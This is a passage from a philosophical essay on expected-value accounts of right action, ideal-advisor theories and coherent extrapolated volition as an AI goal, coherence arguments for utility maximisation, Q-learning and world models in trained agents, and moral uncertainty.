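Mason objects that an agent's actual beliefs could be crazy. A driver with excellent values might be certain that an angel holds back the traffic for him. By Jackson's standard, he acts rightly when he speeds through every junction. Jackson can criticise earlier choices that led to the belief, such as stopping his medication when he knew the danger. But some people acquire absurd beliefs without any earlier fault, and then Jackson has to accept that the act is right and criticise only the belief. This use of "right" seems too generous if the word is meant to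 mark what we can reasonably demand of each other.

Heydari Fard argues that someone with rational credences and good desires can still be blameworthy. In her example, a woman whose watch has been stolen suspects one of the six people in the room because his ethnic group stands out in national crime statistics. Heydari Fard thinks the woman is blameworthy, even though her credence may be rational and her wish to catch the thief is good. The example doesn't quite apply to Jackson's account, which is about acts, because the woman has only formed a suspicion. But it does suggest that we can't direct all moral criticism at an agent's values.

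Her main objection, which she calls the desire-luck problem, concerns the values. Jackson was partly responding to Thomas Nagel's puzzle of moral luck. We tend to think people should answer only for what they control, yet we praise and blame them for outcomes they don't fully control. Jackson avoids some of this puzzle by judging an act by the agent's expectations rather than its outcome. Heydari Fard replies that we don't control our desires either. She cites studies suggesting that people want to help a victim less when they are in a hurry or when other bystanders do nothing, and that they don't notice the change.

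Jackson could add advice on how to acquire the right desires, but Heydari Fard thinks this advice could be self-defeating. Her example is Jalisa, a nurse who has trained herself to be less sensitive to pain so she can do her job well. The same insensitivity hurts her new partner at home. Doing what was best for her patients gave Jalisa the wrong desires in another part of her life.

Luck affects credences as much as desires, since nobody controls all the evidence they come across. If luck disqualifies a standard, it counts against both halves of Jackson's account. The objection also assumes that an act is wrong exactly when the agent is blameworthy for it, which Heydari Fard grants is not obvious. Without that assumption, we can say that Jalisa ought to comfort her partner and that she isn't much to blame for finding it hard. She can comfort him without feeling what another person would feel.

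### Where could an ideal ranking come from?

Jackson's ranking of what a person ought to desire comes from a moral theory, and anyone who doubts that theory will want to know what makes the ranking correct. Another approach starts from a person's own desires and improves the information behind them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. He also describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. In both cases, what the person would want if informed seems a better guide to what is good for them than what they actually want.

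Full-information accounts turn this into a theory. On Peter Railton's version (1986), a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online article by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88, uses an example to explain why the second "want" is needed. Looking up when a film starts is good for someone who wants to see it. A fully informed version of him would not want to look it up, because he would already know, but he would advise his uninformed self to do so.

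David Lewis (1989) proposed that something is valuable if we would want to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith appealed to what we would want if we were fully rational, and expected fully rational people to agree. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he concluded that the earlier book was wrong about what makes basic desires open to criticism, and looked for a better answer in the nature of agency.

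When we combine these accounts with Jackson's, full information helps to fix the values but not the probabilities. We have to ask a fully informed Jill only how she ranks the outcomes, and then combine her ranking with the real Jill's credences. If we asked the informed Jill which drug to prescribe, she would name the cure, and we would be back to objectivism.

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies improving a person's desires. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the reading on the watch determined what time it was, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argues that if a person's desires similarly make things good for her, there is no reason to prefer her informed desires to her actual ones.

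Sobel answers with an analogy to testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. A careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between samples, so that toothpaste or the previous flavour didn't affect the result. These precautions ensure that the taster responds to what each flavour is really like. The tester isn't looking for a best flavour that is independent of the taster's preferences. Similarly, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage quite different from the one she would get.

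This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only adding knowledge of the options, not making the person kinder. A fully informed Ben would understand exactly what a crash is like for its victims, but he might still care very little. We may learn what is good for Ben by considering what he would want if fully informed, but we get Jackson's impartial ranking only if informed people come to agree, as Smith hoped, or if we combine many people's rankings.

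### Does more knowledge change the person?

Sobel had himself attacked full-information accounts in 1994, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many idealised versions, who may give conflicting advice. Choosing the version from one moment seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to trade off their preferences.

Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. An advisor used to perfect knowledge and reasoning might also see the real person's condition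 as we would see severe brain damage, and conclude that that person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati (1995) made a related point, which Norlin (1995) illustrates in a review of her article by describing someone who freely points out his friends' faults. His advisor needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If he lacks empathy himself, the advisor's wishes may move him no more than a chocolate-hater is moved by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate. Rosati also doubted that such an advisor is possible, because fully appreciating both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness seems to require a personality too changeable to prefer either.

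These objections matter for any attempt to separate values from beliefs. If some knowledge is available only to people with certain feelings, we can't always correct a person's beliefs without changing her values.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the advisor is hard to imagine. He adds that the advisor could know only what the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept this more modest account. Sarch (2010) disputes Rosati's premise that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it, and argues that all five of her arguments for it fail. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among her present motivations, so that the advisor takes them into account.

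The modest account seems the most promising of these replies, but the less the advisor knows, the more likely it is that some mistaken desires go uncorrected.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, proposed a similar idealisation, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as a goal for a machine far more intelligent than people. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia Yudkowsky helped found, describes it roughly as doing what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should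 prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave pizza toppings alone.

A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. If you bring lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew this, you have extrapolated a volition. Extrapolation can also involve more than adding facts. Someone who wants revenge on another family might stop wanting it after a long conversation about what revenge does to societies.

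In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky gave the example of a man about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. An AI that only predicted his choices would expect him to drink it. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the model of the man's decisions into basic values and factual beliefs, replacing his beliefs with the AI's, and running the model again.

Suppose the man values a drink of water at 1 and a drink of bleach at −1,000, and his credence that the glass holds water rather than bleach is 0.9999. Drinking then has an expected value of about 0.9 for him. If the AI's credence that the glass holds bleach is 0.999, the expected value under the man's same values is about −999, so the AI should stop him and bring water.

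This corrects the man's beliefs and keeps his values, which would reverse Jackson's account if the man were the one acting. But the AI is the one acting, and it chooses using its own credences. Its values come from a ranking that doesn't depend on what it happens to want. This is Jackson's division, with people's extrapolated wishes in place of a moral theory.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that CEV has an easier task than the theories Sobel attacked, because an AI needs only a good enough estimate of a person's good, whereas a definition has to be right in every case. They suggest that a person's idealised versions could resolve their conflicts by voting and trading in a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each delegate would live only one life, so nobody would need amnesia, but then no delegate could compare all the lives. A commenter also asked why a parliament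 should settle conflicts within a person if it isn't an accepted solution to conflicts between people.

Yudkowsky thinks the advisor needn't live the lives. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather use his current values to judge predicted experiences. He admits that this leaves much of the difficulty, since somebody still has to specify how to do this. He suggests that the advisor who recommends death is making a common human mistake. People typically weigh a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as an equal gain, so a fall from perfection looks terrible. An advisor with consistent values would judge the ordinary life itself, not the fall from perfection.

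Combining different people's values is harder. A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with a serious objection to one version of Bostrom's parliament, in which each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If negotiations fail, the expected value for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would therefore be better off giving the 1 per cent the entire future in return for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random-dictator starting point.

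CEV also assumes that a person given enough time and resources to reflect would arrive at values that some utility function describes. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states this as a hypothesis, and nobody has established it. The Arbital page recommends against CEV as a goal for the first advanced AI and proposes starting with more limited tasks.

### Why correct beliefs and defer to values?

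Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) replaces people's wrong beliefs with right ones but treats their values with much more respect. Wei Dai questioned this in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, asking why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all, and why we should divide them in one particular way.

In one example from the discussion, someone is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that may yield a banana. She might give the banana a probability of 0.5 and like bananas twice as much as apples, or give it a probability of 0.2 and like bananas five times as much. Both descriptions fit her indifference. Now suppose an AI knows that the true probability is 0.4. Under the first description, the gamble is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 apples, so she should take the apple. Under the second, it is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 apples, so she should take the gamble. The AI therefore needs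 to separate her beliefs from her values before it can correct her beliefs.

Dai tentatively offered two explanations of why we divide preferences into a probability function and a utility function. The first is that a mind with a fixed utility function has to revise only its probabilities when it learns something. Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that the pair can be rewritten as two probability functions, but a mind that worked this way would have to revise both. The second is that the division makes communication easier if people start from similar beliefs and differ mainly in their values, because someone you trust can then tell you her conclusion without going through all her evidence.

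Others in the discussion thought that evolution would protect basic values, because an animal that revised its interest in food or sex would leave fewer descendants. A critic replied with the example of a dog that barks, gets hurt and stops barking. We can say that the dog now believes barking leads to pain, or that it now values barking less, and the changed connections in its brain may fit both descriptions equally well. Several people doubted that humans separate values from beliefs very well. In politics, for example, people often judge a factual claim by whether it threatens their interests.

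These explanations of why minds might keep beliefs and values apart don't show that an AI should defer to the values, since a trait can be useful or widespread without deserving respect. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a more relevant intuition, that the standards for judging how well a person's life goes must not be completely alien to her own ends. Correcting the man's belief about the bleach helps him get what he wants, but replacing his values would serve somebody else's ends, unless there is a correct ranking that he has failed to see.

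Jackson thinks there is such a ranking, and that a person's values can be as mistaken as her beliefs. Someone who agrees with him can still have a practical reason for deference, because people disagree about what the ranking is. Arbital compares people in this position to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and neither wants to compromise on a figure in between, but both could accept an AI that works out the answer from the evidence. CEV is supposed to play the same role for values. It allows values to change through knowledge, argument and self-understanding, so ancient Greeks who built such an AI would not have committed it for ever to valuing glorious deaths in battle. The comparison is imperfect because the scientists agree on what would count as evidence about an electron, while people who disagree about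 values may also disagree about which changes of mind are improvements.

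## Can an agent act rightly without calculating expected utility?

On Jackson's account, the right act is the one with the highest expected moral utility. One might claim that a person who acts rightly calculates expected utilities, or, more weakly, that she chooses as if she had. A third claim is only that an agent's choices must fit expected utility theory, however the agent arrives at them. Consequentialists can give up the first claim without much loss. Hardly anyone works out expected utilities before acting, so that claim would seem to make right action very rare. The other two remain in dispute, especially for artificial agents.

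### Criterion and procedure

In ethics, a criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure is how someone decides what to do. The same distinction applies to choosing the quickest route to the station. The quickest route is the one that takes the least time, but a driver who stopped to time every route would miss the train.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the view that an act is right if no alternative would produce more good. Critics had objected that nobody could apply such a theory. *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales, 1973), a Polish version of the article, presents three of their arguments. The first is that someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided to let him drown. The second is that someone who considers every trivial option, such as taking one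 step to the left or two, will never do anything. The third is that calculating is itself an act. An agent who can do A or B can also do C, which is to calculate first. To choose between A, B and C, she would need a further calculation D, and so on for ever.

Utilitarians usually answered that people can follow rules of thumb, such as keeping promises, because experience shows that these mostly turn out well. The critics replied that the agent must still work out whether to follow the rule this time, so the regress starts again. The distinction gives a better answer, because the regress depends on the assumption that an agent must calculate before she may act, and a theory of what makes acts right doesn't include that assumption. A man who jumps into the river without thinking acts rightly if the rescue does the most good.

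One objection is harder to answer. Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that most of the English will comply, so he can heat his own room to 70°F without harming the war effort, and one more person will be warm. If everyone reasoned like this, the war effort would suffer. Bales can reply that this shows only that the procedure is bad for a whole population to follow, not that the criterion is false. But Brandt also thought that the Frenchman should bear an equal share of the burden. That objection applies to the criterion itself, which still implies that heating the room is right if the Frenchman's forecast is correct.

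### Railton's husband

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a "sophisticated consequentialist" who accepts this distinction. Such a person is committed to leading the life that would in fact do the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Railton's example is Juan, who does a great deal for his wife and explains that he loves her. When a friend asks about needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better for having such marriages, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who was most in need. He usually acts out of love, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible.

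Deliberating about consequences can also defeat its own purpose. A timid employee who thinks about whether to ask for a raise will lose his nerve. A self-conscious man who keeps wondering how to behave at a party will behave awkwardly, and a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentrating risks losing his concentration.

Emergencies show how the best disposition can sometimes lead to a wrong act. Suppose that in nine emergencies out of ten, prompt help does 10 units of good and help after deliberation does only 2, because it comes late. In the tenth, prompt help is misguided and does 5 units of harm, which a moment's thought would have prevented. Over ten emergencies, someone who always helps at once does 9 × 10 − 5 = 85 units of good, and someone who always deliberates does 18. The prompt helper has the better disposition, but still acts wrongly in the tenth case. (Railton judges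 acts by their actual results, but notes that his main arguments also work with expected value.)

Railton allows that a person with the best available character may knowingly do the wrong thing. Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip to see her, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well. Railton says the trip is wrong. But if Juan were the kind of person who would stay at home, he would be less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and might do less good over his whole life.

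This is consistent, though many people will find it odd to tell Juan that he ought to be the kind of person who makes the trip and ought not to make it. Robert Adams had suggested avoiding the conflict by calling an act a duty when the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Railton rejects this because the most useful conscience may sometimes demand an act with worse consequences than the alternatives. Tucker objects in *Consequentialism and Our Best Selves* that accounts like Railton's overlook how motives affect the outcome independently of the acts they lead to. On his view, a person should have a motive exactly when having it would make the outcome best, and only motives within her psychological control count as alternatives. Most people would therefore keep their love of family and friends.

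### What should move the agent?

Jackson's account makes rightness depend on the agent's credences, so he can't say, as Railton can, that it has nothing to do with her mind. But he doesn't require her to calculate expected utility. Heydari Fard quotes his remark that a spontaneous act is "action without conscious reviewing of belief", not action without belief. Jill, the doctor who must choose between a safe drug and two risky ones, might prescribe the safe drug without stopping to think. Her belief that either of the others could kill her patient still explains why she doesn't prescribe them.

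He also denies that the agent should want to maximise expected utility. The correct ranking already gives John's recovery its value, and expected utility weights that value by Jill's credences, so adding value for maximising expected utility would be "double counting". With the earlier figures, a complete cure is worth 100 and a partial cure 90. If Jill added 20 for choosing the act with the highest expected utility, a partial cure from the safe drug would be worth 110, more than a complete cure from the risky drug. But John is no better off with a partial cure because Jill chose well. She should care about his health, and the formula describes how that concern and her credences together support one drug.

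This also answers Michael Stocker, who objected that modern moral theories require people to act for the sake of goodness or rightness as such. Tucker discusses a similar answer from Chappell (2021), who thinks that each particular good an act does helps make it right, and that "maximises the good" only summarises these goods. On this view, if Sally does the most good by giving Charlie Brown her sweets, his happiness should move her. Tucker objects that caring about particular people could also turn out badly for them, in which case a consequentialist shouldn't recommend it. Jackson has a partial defence, since his account is about which act is right, and an agent who knows that a way of thinking does harm will give it a low expected value.

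That defence depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the timid employee doesn't know that deliberating makes him lose his nerve, and expects it to help. He should then deliberate by Jackson's standard but not by Railton's, because deliberating will in fact keep him from getting the raise.

### Is a criterion any use if nobody consults it?

Railton rejects the objection that consequentialism is too vague to guide anyone if a consequentialist need never think about consequences. He argues that the theory's criterion is definite, and that finding which procedures best satisfy it is a difficult empirical question. He adds that a consequentialist who recommended one procedure regardless of its results would be contradicting himself.

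The reply works best when someone consults the criterion at a different time from the act. A hospital can compare two checklists by patient outcomes and then tell its nurses to follow the better one. The nurses don't weigh outcomes at the bedside, but the criterion has still guided what they do. The reply is less helpful to a single person in a new situation who has no record of how different procedures have performed. Heydari Fard points out that Jackson is in the same position as Railton, since both leave the choice of procedure to evidence.

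Replacing actual value with expected value doesn't make the theory easier to apply. Feldman, the objectivist who discussed a case like Jill's in 1986, later argued that utilitarians who worry about impracticality should not turn to expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difficulty with a robot that needs credences and utilities for combinations of just 50 independent propositions. Without simplifying assumptions, the robot needs a probability and a utility for each of the 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) combinations. A doctor who follows a rule of thumb therefore isn't neglecting a calculation she could easily have done.

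### Choosing as if one had calculated

The lecture notes treat the principle of maximising expected utility as a claim about which acts are rational, not about the agent's internal processes. Calculating can even be a mistake by the principle's own standard. If turning left has an expected utility of 10 and turning right 6, and calculating this reduces utility by 1, then calculating and turning left yields only 9. An ideally rational agent would turn left straight away because, in the model, she already knows everything that follows from her evidence.

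People can often choose well without calculating expected utility every time, by relying on habits, plans and a willingness to follow instructions. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop needn't reconsider at every step unless something unexpected happens. People need such methods because their minds are limited. Anyone who could see every logical consequence of her beliefs could win a £100 prize for naming the prime factors of 82,717 (181 and 457) within ten seconds, but real people can't see that much. Finding out more before choosing can still be worthwhile. If one turning is worth 10 and the other 6, someone who doesn't know which is which gets 8 on average by guessing, whereas giving up 1 to find out leaves her with 9.

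The representation theorems are consistent with this view because they concern preferences, not mechanisms. One walker might multiply credences by utilities, while another takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark enough. If they would make the same choices in every case, and those choices satisfy the axioms, the theorems represent both walkers as maximising expected utility. That doesn't show that either walker's brain stores a utility.

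AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reports the observation that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A creature that just twitches does so if we give the highest utility to the exact history in which it twitches like that. To learn anything from describing an agent as if it maximised utility, we have to restrict what the utilities can be about, for instance to money, energy or where objects end up.

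### Must a capable agent's choices fit the theory?

The usual argument for obeying the axioms of expected utility theory is that an agent who violates them can end up worse off by her own standards. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something she prefers. Starting with C, she pays to get B, then A, then C again, and is three pennies poorer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines whether such arguments can support the theory as a whole. The agent must know in advance what choices she will face, because otherwise ignorance could explain her loss.

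Writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict that capable AI systems would maximise expected utility. They hold that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Capable systems, they reason, would avoid such strategies. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem proves the claim about dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose credences break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they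 do not constrain preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because assigning each option a number would imply that she either prefers one or is indifferent.

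In a money pump for such an agent, she can keep the egg plus a dollar or move on to a second choice, between the album and the egg alone. She has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so she may move on and then take the egg alone, losing a dollar she could have kept.

But her preferences don't force her to do this. Thornley suggests she could follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. So once she has passed up the egg plus a dollar, she takes the album. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which choices are coming, and she can predict what she will do later. It also protects her from every money pump for completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against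 her either.

In *What do coherence arguments actually prove*, an online discussion from the following year, Yudkowsky replies that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them in whichever direction completes the pump. The policy blocks the pump, because the agent does object once she has turned down something better. Yudkowsky also argues that completeness and transitivity, together with the complete class theorem, give a coherence theorem after all. Another participant argues that the policy gradually fills in the agent's preferences as she makes choices. If chance determines which trades she will meet, she may have to fill in the gaps beforehand or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley answers that chance can leave any agent, even one with complete preferences, worse off than if she had chosen differently.

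Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance in ways that complete those preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen disputes their claim that agents that don't do so play strictly dominated strategies, and presents theorems to the contrary. Wentworth agrees with Thornley that none of the classic theorems shows, in any interesting sense, that a powerful agent must be an expected utility maximiser. Proving this would first require a mathematical definition of a powerful agent.

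Even complete preferences over money aren't enough to determine which action is right. In a bet mentioned in the discussion, an agent can pay a dollar to call a coin toss and receive three dollars if she is correct, or she can pass.

| Option | Gain if heads | Gain if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | 2 | −1 |
| Call tails | −1 | 2 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 |

Neither call dominates passing, because a wrong call does worse than passing. But passing never maximises expected winnings. If p is the agent's credence in heads, calling heads is worth 3p − 1 and calling tails is worth 2 − 3p, and at least one of these is always 0.5 or more. An agent who chose her call by tossing a second coin would average 0.5 whichever way the first coin landed. This beats passing only if she already cares about averages, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish.

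Thornley is right about what the theorems establish, but it doesn't follow that trained agents will have preferential gaps. He says that they may maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that agents that don't could still be dangerous. The dispute also bears on Jackson, because a moral ranking might have gaps. Railton's list of goods includes knowledge, solidarity and beauty, and he supposes that each can have a weight. If some of them can't be weighed against each other, there may be no act with the highest expected value, though an agent could still avoid acts that are worse than others available to her.

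### One number for value and belief

Q-learning gives an example of an artificial agent that can choose well without calculating expected utility from separate parts. Q stands for the number it stores for each action in each state. Rawat and Rust give the rule for updating it, which in slightly simpler notation is:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + β × best next Q − old Q)

r is the reward the agent has just received, and "best next Q" is the highest number stored for any action in the state it has reached. As before, β is the discount factor, while α, the step size, determines how far each experience moves the estimate. The part in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just experienced and what it had estimated, so Q goes up if things went better than estimated.

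Suppose an agent can go to one place for food or another for water. Food is worth 10 but is there only 80 per cent of the time, while water is worth 6 and is always there. Each trip ends the task, so there is no next Q to add. Both Q-values start at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. If the agent finds food on its first trip, Q for food becomes 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1. If it finds food again, Q becomes 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 1.9. If the third trip yields nothing, Q falls to 1.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 1.9) = 1.71. After many trips to each place, Q for food hovers around 8 (0.8 × 10) and Q for water settles near 6. The agent then chooses food, which has the higher expected utility, without having stored the probability 0.8 or the value 10.

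Now suppose food becomes worth only 5, perhaps because the agent is no longer hungry. An agent that stores the two parts separately replaces 10 with 5 as soon as it learns this, multiplies by 0.8 and gets 4. It goes for water on the next trip. The Q-learner's estimate for food is still 8, so it keeps going for food. On average, each further trip moves its estimate a tenth of the remaining distance towards 4, so the estimate takes seven trips to fall below 6.

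| Agent | Number for food | Number for water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before the change | 8 | 6 | food |
| Separate parts, just after | 4 | 6 | water |
| Q-learner, just after | 8 | 6 | food |
| Q-learner, seven food trips later (average) | 5.9 | 6 | water |

A larger step size would speed up relearning but make the estimates change more after each lucky or unlucky trip. Rawat and Rust report a proof that Q-learning converges on the correct numbers if the step size shrinks slowly enough and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A step size of 1/t on trip t shrinks slowly enough and makes Q a plain average of past rewards. But after 100 trips with an average reward of 8, the agent would need more than 100 trips averaging 4 before its estimate fell below 6.

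Q would drift down in the same way if food were still worth 10 but turned up only 40 per cent of the time, because its average reward would again be 4.

Jackson's defence of spontaneous action doesn't apply to the Q-learner. Jill acts without reviewing her beliefs, but she still has them, and if a colleague told her that drug B was the cure, she would change her prescription without first having to harm a patient. The Q-learner has no belief about food that it could revise separately from the food's value. It may still satisfy an objective criterion such as Railton's, because its choices lead to the best outcomes in a stable environment. Its designers consult the reward function when they train it, much as the hospital consults patients' outcomes when it picks a checklist.

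### Do trained agents form world models anyway?

The agent in the food example has only two numbers. A large neural network trained by a similar method might learn to represent how the world works because this helps it earn reward, even if nobody built a model into it. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, meaning that someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

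The proof has the agent choose between two outcomes to aim for, and uses its choices to estimate the probabilities it acts on. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. We ask the agent to pull the lever ten times, but first to move left if it will aim for "the door opens at most k times" or right if it will aim for "more than k times". The chance of more than six openings is about 0.65, so a competent agent moves right when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so it moves left when k is 7. This switch shows that the agent treats the probability as roughly 0.7. More pulls make the estimate more precise, which is why agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models. The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that it can always get back to any state. The theorem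 does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, and these need no such model.

Like the representation theorems, this is a result about choices. It shows that the information is somewhere in the policy, but not that one part of the network stores it or that the agent consults it when it acts. Researchers have to examine the inside of the network to establish either of those.

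In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers had given it no model of the game and no planning algorithm. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read its internal activity. They found that, for each square, the network represented the direction from which the player would step onto it and the direction in which a box would leave it. These representations amounted to a plan, which the network improved as it ran. When the researchers altered the representations to describe a different route, the agent often took that route, so the plans were influencing its moves.

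In the same year, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues examined the internals of a network of the same type and found part of the mechanism it uses to plan. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using connections that encode how each move changes a position. Those connections are part of a learned transition model, the counterpart of the 0.8 that the simple Q-learner never stores.

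So an agent can acquire something like separate beliefs without anyone designing them. But the Sokoban network had no need to represent its goal in a form that could change independently of its plans, because the reward for getting boxes onto targets stayed the same throughout training. The agents in Richens's theorem, by contrast, receive a new goal with each task and have to act on it immediately, as the agent with separate parts did when food lost half its value. A network that has always had one goal might plan many moves ahead and still need retraining before it could pursue another.

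## What should an agent do when it is unsure what is valuable?

People can be unsure what is good as well as what will happen. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, describes a man, Red, who has one pill that can relieve either another man's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain. Even if Red knows exactly what the pill will do in either case, he doesn't know how much an animal's pain matters morally.

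Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Jackson takes values from the correct moral theory, so his account implies that Red ought to do whatever that theory recommends. Red can't use this advice, just as Jill, the doctor with three drugs, can't use the advice to prescribe the cure. An obvious alternative is to let Red have credences about values too.

### Expected value across moral theories

The best-known rule of this kind tells the agent to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the case for choosing it if that theory is true. The formula resembles the one for expected utility:

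EC(A) = Σ C(T) × V(A on T), summed over every theory T

C(T) is the agent's credence in theory T, and V(A on T) is the choiceworthiness of act A according to T. If the agent is also unsure of the facts, V is itself an expected value.

Suppose Red takes two theories seriously. On the equal theory, an animal's pain matters as much as a human's, and relieving its pain is worth 40. On the unequal theory, it matters a tenth as much, and relieving it is worth 4. Relieving Blue's pain is worth 10 on both theories. If Red's credence in the equal theory is 0.2, the expected value of helping the animal is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2, and the expected value of helping Blue is 10. Red should help the animal, even though he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that helping Blue is better.

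Under a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, Red follows the theory he thinks most probable and ignores the rest, so he helps Blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule can be reckless, because it can permit an act that is a moral disaster according to a theory with a credence of 49 per cent. The rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose Red divides the unequal theory into ten versions that put the value of animal pain at slightly different fractions, and has a credence of 0.08 in each. The equal theory, at 0.2, is now his favourite, although his opinion of animals has hardly changed. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022 after finding that an agent who follows it can make a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory she takes seriously, than another series she could have chosen.

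Riedener supports the expected-value rule with a theorem. A ranking of options under moral uncertainty must order them by their expected value across theories if it obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and, roughly, follows the theories wherever they agree. But the theorem assumes that the theories' values can be compared precisely.

### Can we compare value across theories?

In this calculation, Red assumed that relieving Blue is worth the same on both theories. But a utility scale has no natural unit, so multiplying all the values of the unequal theory by ten leaves its recommendations unchanged. Relieving Blue is then worth 100 on that theory and relieving the animal 40. The two theories now assign the same value to relieving the animal but different values to relieving Blue.

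| What both theories value equally | Helping Blue | Helping the animal | Better act | Credence in the equal theory needed to favour the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's relief | 10 | 11.2 | animal | above 1/6 |
| The animal's relief | 82 | 40 | Blue | above 2/3 |

Red's credences and each theory's ranking of the acts are the same in both rows. But whether Red should help Blue depends on whether we describe the unequal theory as giving less weight to animals or more weight to humans, and neither theory determines which description is correct.

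One proposal is to look for common ground between the theories. Someone who is sure that welfare is valuable, but unsure whether beauty is, can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same whether or not beauty is valuable. This works well when one theory is just another theory with a value added. But Red has two candidates for common ground, and they lead to opposite advice. A Kantian theory, in which what matters is whether an act violates a duty, may have no common ground with utilitarianism.

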